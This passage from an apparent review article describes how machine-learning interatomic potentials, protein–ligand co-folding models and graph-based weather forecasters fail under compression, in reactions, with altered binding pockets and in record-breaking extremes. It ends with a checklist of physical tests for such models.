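Compression is a clean test of this weakness because it forces atoms closer together than in ordinary materials. In *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure* (2025), Loew, Schmidt and colleagues recalculated 190,000 materials at pressures up to 150 gigapascals, about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. They used each potential to find the settled structure of the test materials. The table gives the average energy error, in meV per atom, for six of the eight potentials they tested and for two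 fine-tuned versions.

| Potential | 0 GPa | 50 GPa | 150 GPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN | 4.1 | 16.5 | 41.7 |
| ORB-v3 | 4.7 | 26.2 | 113.8 |
| GRACE | 5.8 | 23.6 | 163.3 |
| MACE-MPA-0 | 6.9 | 41.1 | 163.5 |
| MatterSim | 11.1 | 40.7 | 76.6 |
| M3GNet | 33.8 | 116.6 | 346.8 |
| eSEN, fine-tuned | 24.6 | 23.4 | 32.4 |
| MatterSim, fine-tuned | 73.5 | 21.0 | 31.1 |

ORB-v3 was nearly as good as eSEN without pressure, but its error at 150 gigapascals was almost three times as large. Loew and colleagues suggest this is because its developers had removed randomly displaced and rescaled structures from the training data. MatterSim's developers had included simulations at very high pressure, and its error grew more slowly.

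Fine-tuning on compressed structures made the models more accurate at high pressure but less accurate elsewhere. MatterSim's error at 150 gigapascals fell by more than half, while its error at zero pressure rose more than sixfold. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Loew and colleagues expect that mixing some of the old data into the fine-tuning would reduce the forgetting.

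In *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*, De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with potentials trained on MatPES, a newer and more consistent set of DFT calculations. They measured errors in *enthalpy*, the energy plus the pressure times the volume. At 25 gigapascals, the errors of five published potentials were all between 56 and 68 meV per atom. At 150 gigapascals, they ranged from 381 to 4,976 meV per atom. TensorNet was the most accurate at ambient pressure of the four potentials trained on MatPES alone, but at 150 gigapascals it was the least accurate of all five.

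The potentials failed in different ways. TensorNet and QET gave the crystals too little resistance to compression, so the simulated crystals collapsed, with volume errors of 31 and 25 per cent. MACE-MatPES-0 predicted the volume to within 3.9 per cent but gave that structure far too low an energy, so a test of volumes alone would have missed most of its error.

The starting structures were within about 2 per cent of the correct volume because another potential had relaxed them at the same pressure. At every pressure tested, returning these structures unchanged would have given a smaller volume error than any of the five potentials did. Few benchmarks include this baseline, although it takes almost no effort.

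De Breuck and colleagues trained their own potential, Tuga-FF, on both ordinary and compressed structures. Its error was 13.6 meV per atom at ambient pressure and 21 at 150 gigapascals, so training on high-pressure structures did not have to make it less accurate at low pressure. Tuga-FF uses only distances and angles, without spherical tensors, which suggests that suitable data mattered more here than a richer form of equivariance. Architecture still mattered when such data were missing, since four of the five published potentials were trained on the same data but had very different errors at 150 gigapascals.

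### Chemical reactions

During a reaction, atoms pass only briefly through high-energy arrangements, so ordinary training data contain few of them. *Universal Interatomic Potentials as Configuration-Space Generators for One-Shot and Iterative Fine-Tuning* (Hänseroth, Flötotto and Dreßler, 2026) tested five universal potentials on seven systems. The potentials did well on standard benchmarks, but without further training they did not reliably reproduce reactions or other processes with high energy barriers. One such process was the jump of a vacancy, the empty site left by a missing sulfur atom, in molybdenum disulfide.

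To fix this, they use the universal potential only to generate candidate arrangements in a long simulation. They then recalculate a selection of these with DFT and train a specialised model on the results. Errors in the universal potential therefore affect which arrangements enter the training data, but not their energies and forces. However, if the simulation never crosses an energy barrier, the data will still lack the arrangements at the top of that barrier.

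The gains from fine-tuning can be large. In *Fine-Tuning Unifies Foundational Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Architectures at ab initio Accuracy* (Hänseroth, Flötotto and colleagues, 2026), training on 2,000 frames from a short DFT simulation of each compound reduced force errors by factors of 5 to 15 across five architectures. Fine-tuning to predict vibrations may need much less data. *Targeted fine-tuning of machine-learning interatomic potentials for phonons and phase transitions* (Grandel, Benner and George, 2026) reports substantial improvements from as few as ten structures of the target material.

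Not every reaction task needs this step. *FragmentFlow* (2026) presents a method for generating transition states, the high-energy arrangements that molecules pass through as they react. Its developers compared energies from UMA, a universal potential trained on a much wider range of chemistry, with those from a conventional quantum-chemical calculation. They judged UMA accurate enough to rank their candidates, which it did in seconds instead of hours. Comparing energies of given structures is an easier test than simulating a whole reaction, because errors cannot accumulate.

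### Proteins with altered binding sites

AlphaFold 3 and similar models predict where a *ligand*, a small molecule such as a drug, attaches to a protein. Chemists may use the prediction to decide which compounds to make. A model can place a ligand correctly because it has learned which contacts hold the ligand in place, or because it has seen similar proteins with a ligand in the same spot. Its accuracy on an ordinary test set does not show which of these is the reason.

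Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, separated them by altering the protein. Their main example was the enzyme CDK2, which holds the molecule ATP in a pocket. They replaced the amino acids lining the pocket in three ways:

- with glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove most of the contacts that hold ATP;
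- with phenylalanine, whose bulky side chain fills the pocket;
- with amino acids of very different shape and chemistry.

After the change to glycine, AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 all still placed ATP much as before. When phenylalanine filled the pocket, the predictions were still biased towards the original site, and some had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible.

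The models were over-robust, in the sense Gosch and colleagues used for graphs, because their predictions stayed the same when the right answer changed. This evidence is limited because the expected answers came from chemical reasoning, not from measurements on the altered proteins. Overlapping atoms are a clearer sign of failure because they can be ruled out without an experiment. Rotational symmetry does not prevent these errors, since a model whose prediction rotates exactly with the protein can still put the ligand in a pocket that no longer exists.

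### Weather forecasts on a sphere

GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, forecasts the weather up to ten days ahead in steps of six hours. Its data lie on a grid of latitudes and longitudes with about a million points, which crowd together near the poles. The network therefore does most of its work on a more even mesh. The designers start with an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces and 12 corners, and divide every triangle into four, six times over, which gives 40,962 nodes. Each step then has three stages:

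1. Grid points send messages to nearby mesh nodes.
2. The mesh nodes exchange messages in 16 layers.
3. The mesh nodes send messages back to the grid, which gives the weather six hours later.

The mesh keeps the edges of all its coarser versions. The longest edges, from the original icosahedron, span about 7,000 kilometres, so information can cross an ocean in one layer instead of passing through dozens of nodes, which avoids the long message chains that cause over-squashing.

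The AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), also uses graph layers to move data from the grid to a coarser one and back. Between these two steps, it uses a transformer in which each node attends only to a limited window of other nodes. Neither model is equivariant under every rotation of the sphere, nor should it be, because the Earth's spin, continents and mountains make some places different from others.

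Weather services use both designs regularly. ECMWF made the AIFS operational in February 2025, alongside its physics-based model. The United States weather service followed in December 2025 with a system built by training GraphCast further. Jespersen (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks for Astrophysics and Cosmology*, cites GraphCast as a graph network that forecasts better than leading numerical models.

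That advantage does not extend to record-breaking weather. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) compared GraphCast and two other learned models with ECMWF's physics-based forecast, which had smaller errors for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast ranges. The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were, and their temperature errors grew with the margin by which a record was broken. As with softened potentials, the predictions stayed too close to the conditions that dominate the training data. Because records are so rare, these errors barely change an average over all days.

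Deliberate tampering is a separate risk. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, a later Google DeepMind model that produces many possible forecasts and also works on an icosahedral mesh. By changing less than 0.1 per cent of the measurements, they made it forecast hurricanes, heat waves and heavy rain that were not coming. They compare this to tampering with one satellite's data, and report that the changes were statistically indistinguishable from natural noise. Forecasting centres normally combine new readings with an earlier forecast and reject implausible readings before running the model, so an attacker would also have to get the false readings through that step.

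### A checklist of physical tests

These tests need little or no new training, and each targets a failure that average test error can miss.

1. **Check conservation.** Run a simulation that should keep its total energy constant, without a thermostat, and record the drift per picosecond. If a thermostat is necessary, measure the temperature of each element separately. For a weather model, track quantities such as the total mass of the atmosphere.
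2. **Run for as long as the application will.** Use several starting points, including rare states, and compare measurable properties such as diffusion with a reference. Report how many runs failed, because an average over the stable parts leaves out the worst results.
3. **Look for errors with a consistent sign.** Plot predictions against reference values for high-energy states or extreme weather and fit the slope. A slope well below 1 means that the model underestimates extremes.
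4. **Try extreme and impossible inputs.** Push two atoms together and check that the energy rises steeply. Compress the material, or fill the binding pocket. Include a baseline that returns its input unchanged.
5. **Test the claimed symmetry.** Rotate the input or renumber its nodes and run the model again. Jespersen recommends this even when the design is supposed to guarantee the result.
6. **Repeat the old tests after fine-tuning.** MatterSim's results show how much accuracy a model can lose outside the conditions it was fine-tuned for.
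7. **Use real data.** A model trained on simulations also learns their mistakes.

The last test, on real observations, is often missing. Jespersen reviewed about sixty astrophysics analyses that used graph networks, and only one in five included any. The share was about one in four for work on instruments such as neutrino detectors and one in six for the rest. Telescopes miss faint galaxies, mismeasure positions and cover only part of the sky, whereas a simulation has none of these faults unless someone adds them. Jespersen argues that the gap between simulated and real data usually harms graph networks less than similar methods, but so few analyses use real data that this claim has hardly been tested.

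When all the data come from one large simulated graph, he also advises splitting it into training and test regions with a buffer between them. The buffer must be wider than the distance over which the network passes messages, so that no test node receives information from the training region.

The same caution applies to interatomic potentials, since most of the errors above measure disagreement with DFT, not with experiment. Loew and colleagues note that the version of DFT used for their data leaves out a weak attraction between layers, so it overestimates the volume of layered materials. A potential that reproduced those calculations perfectly would have the same error, and only a comparison with measured crystals would reveal it.
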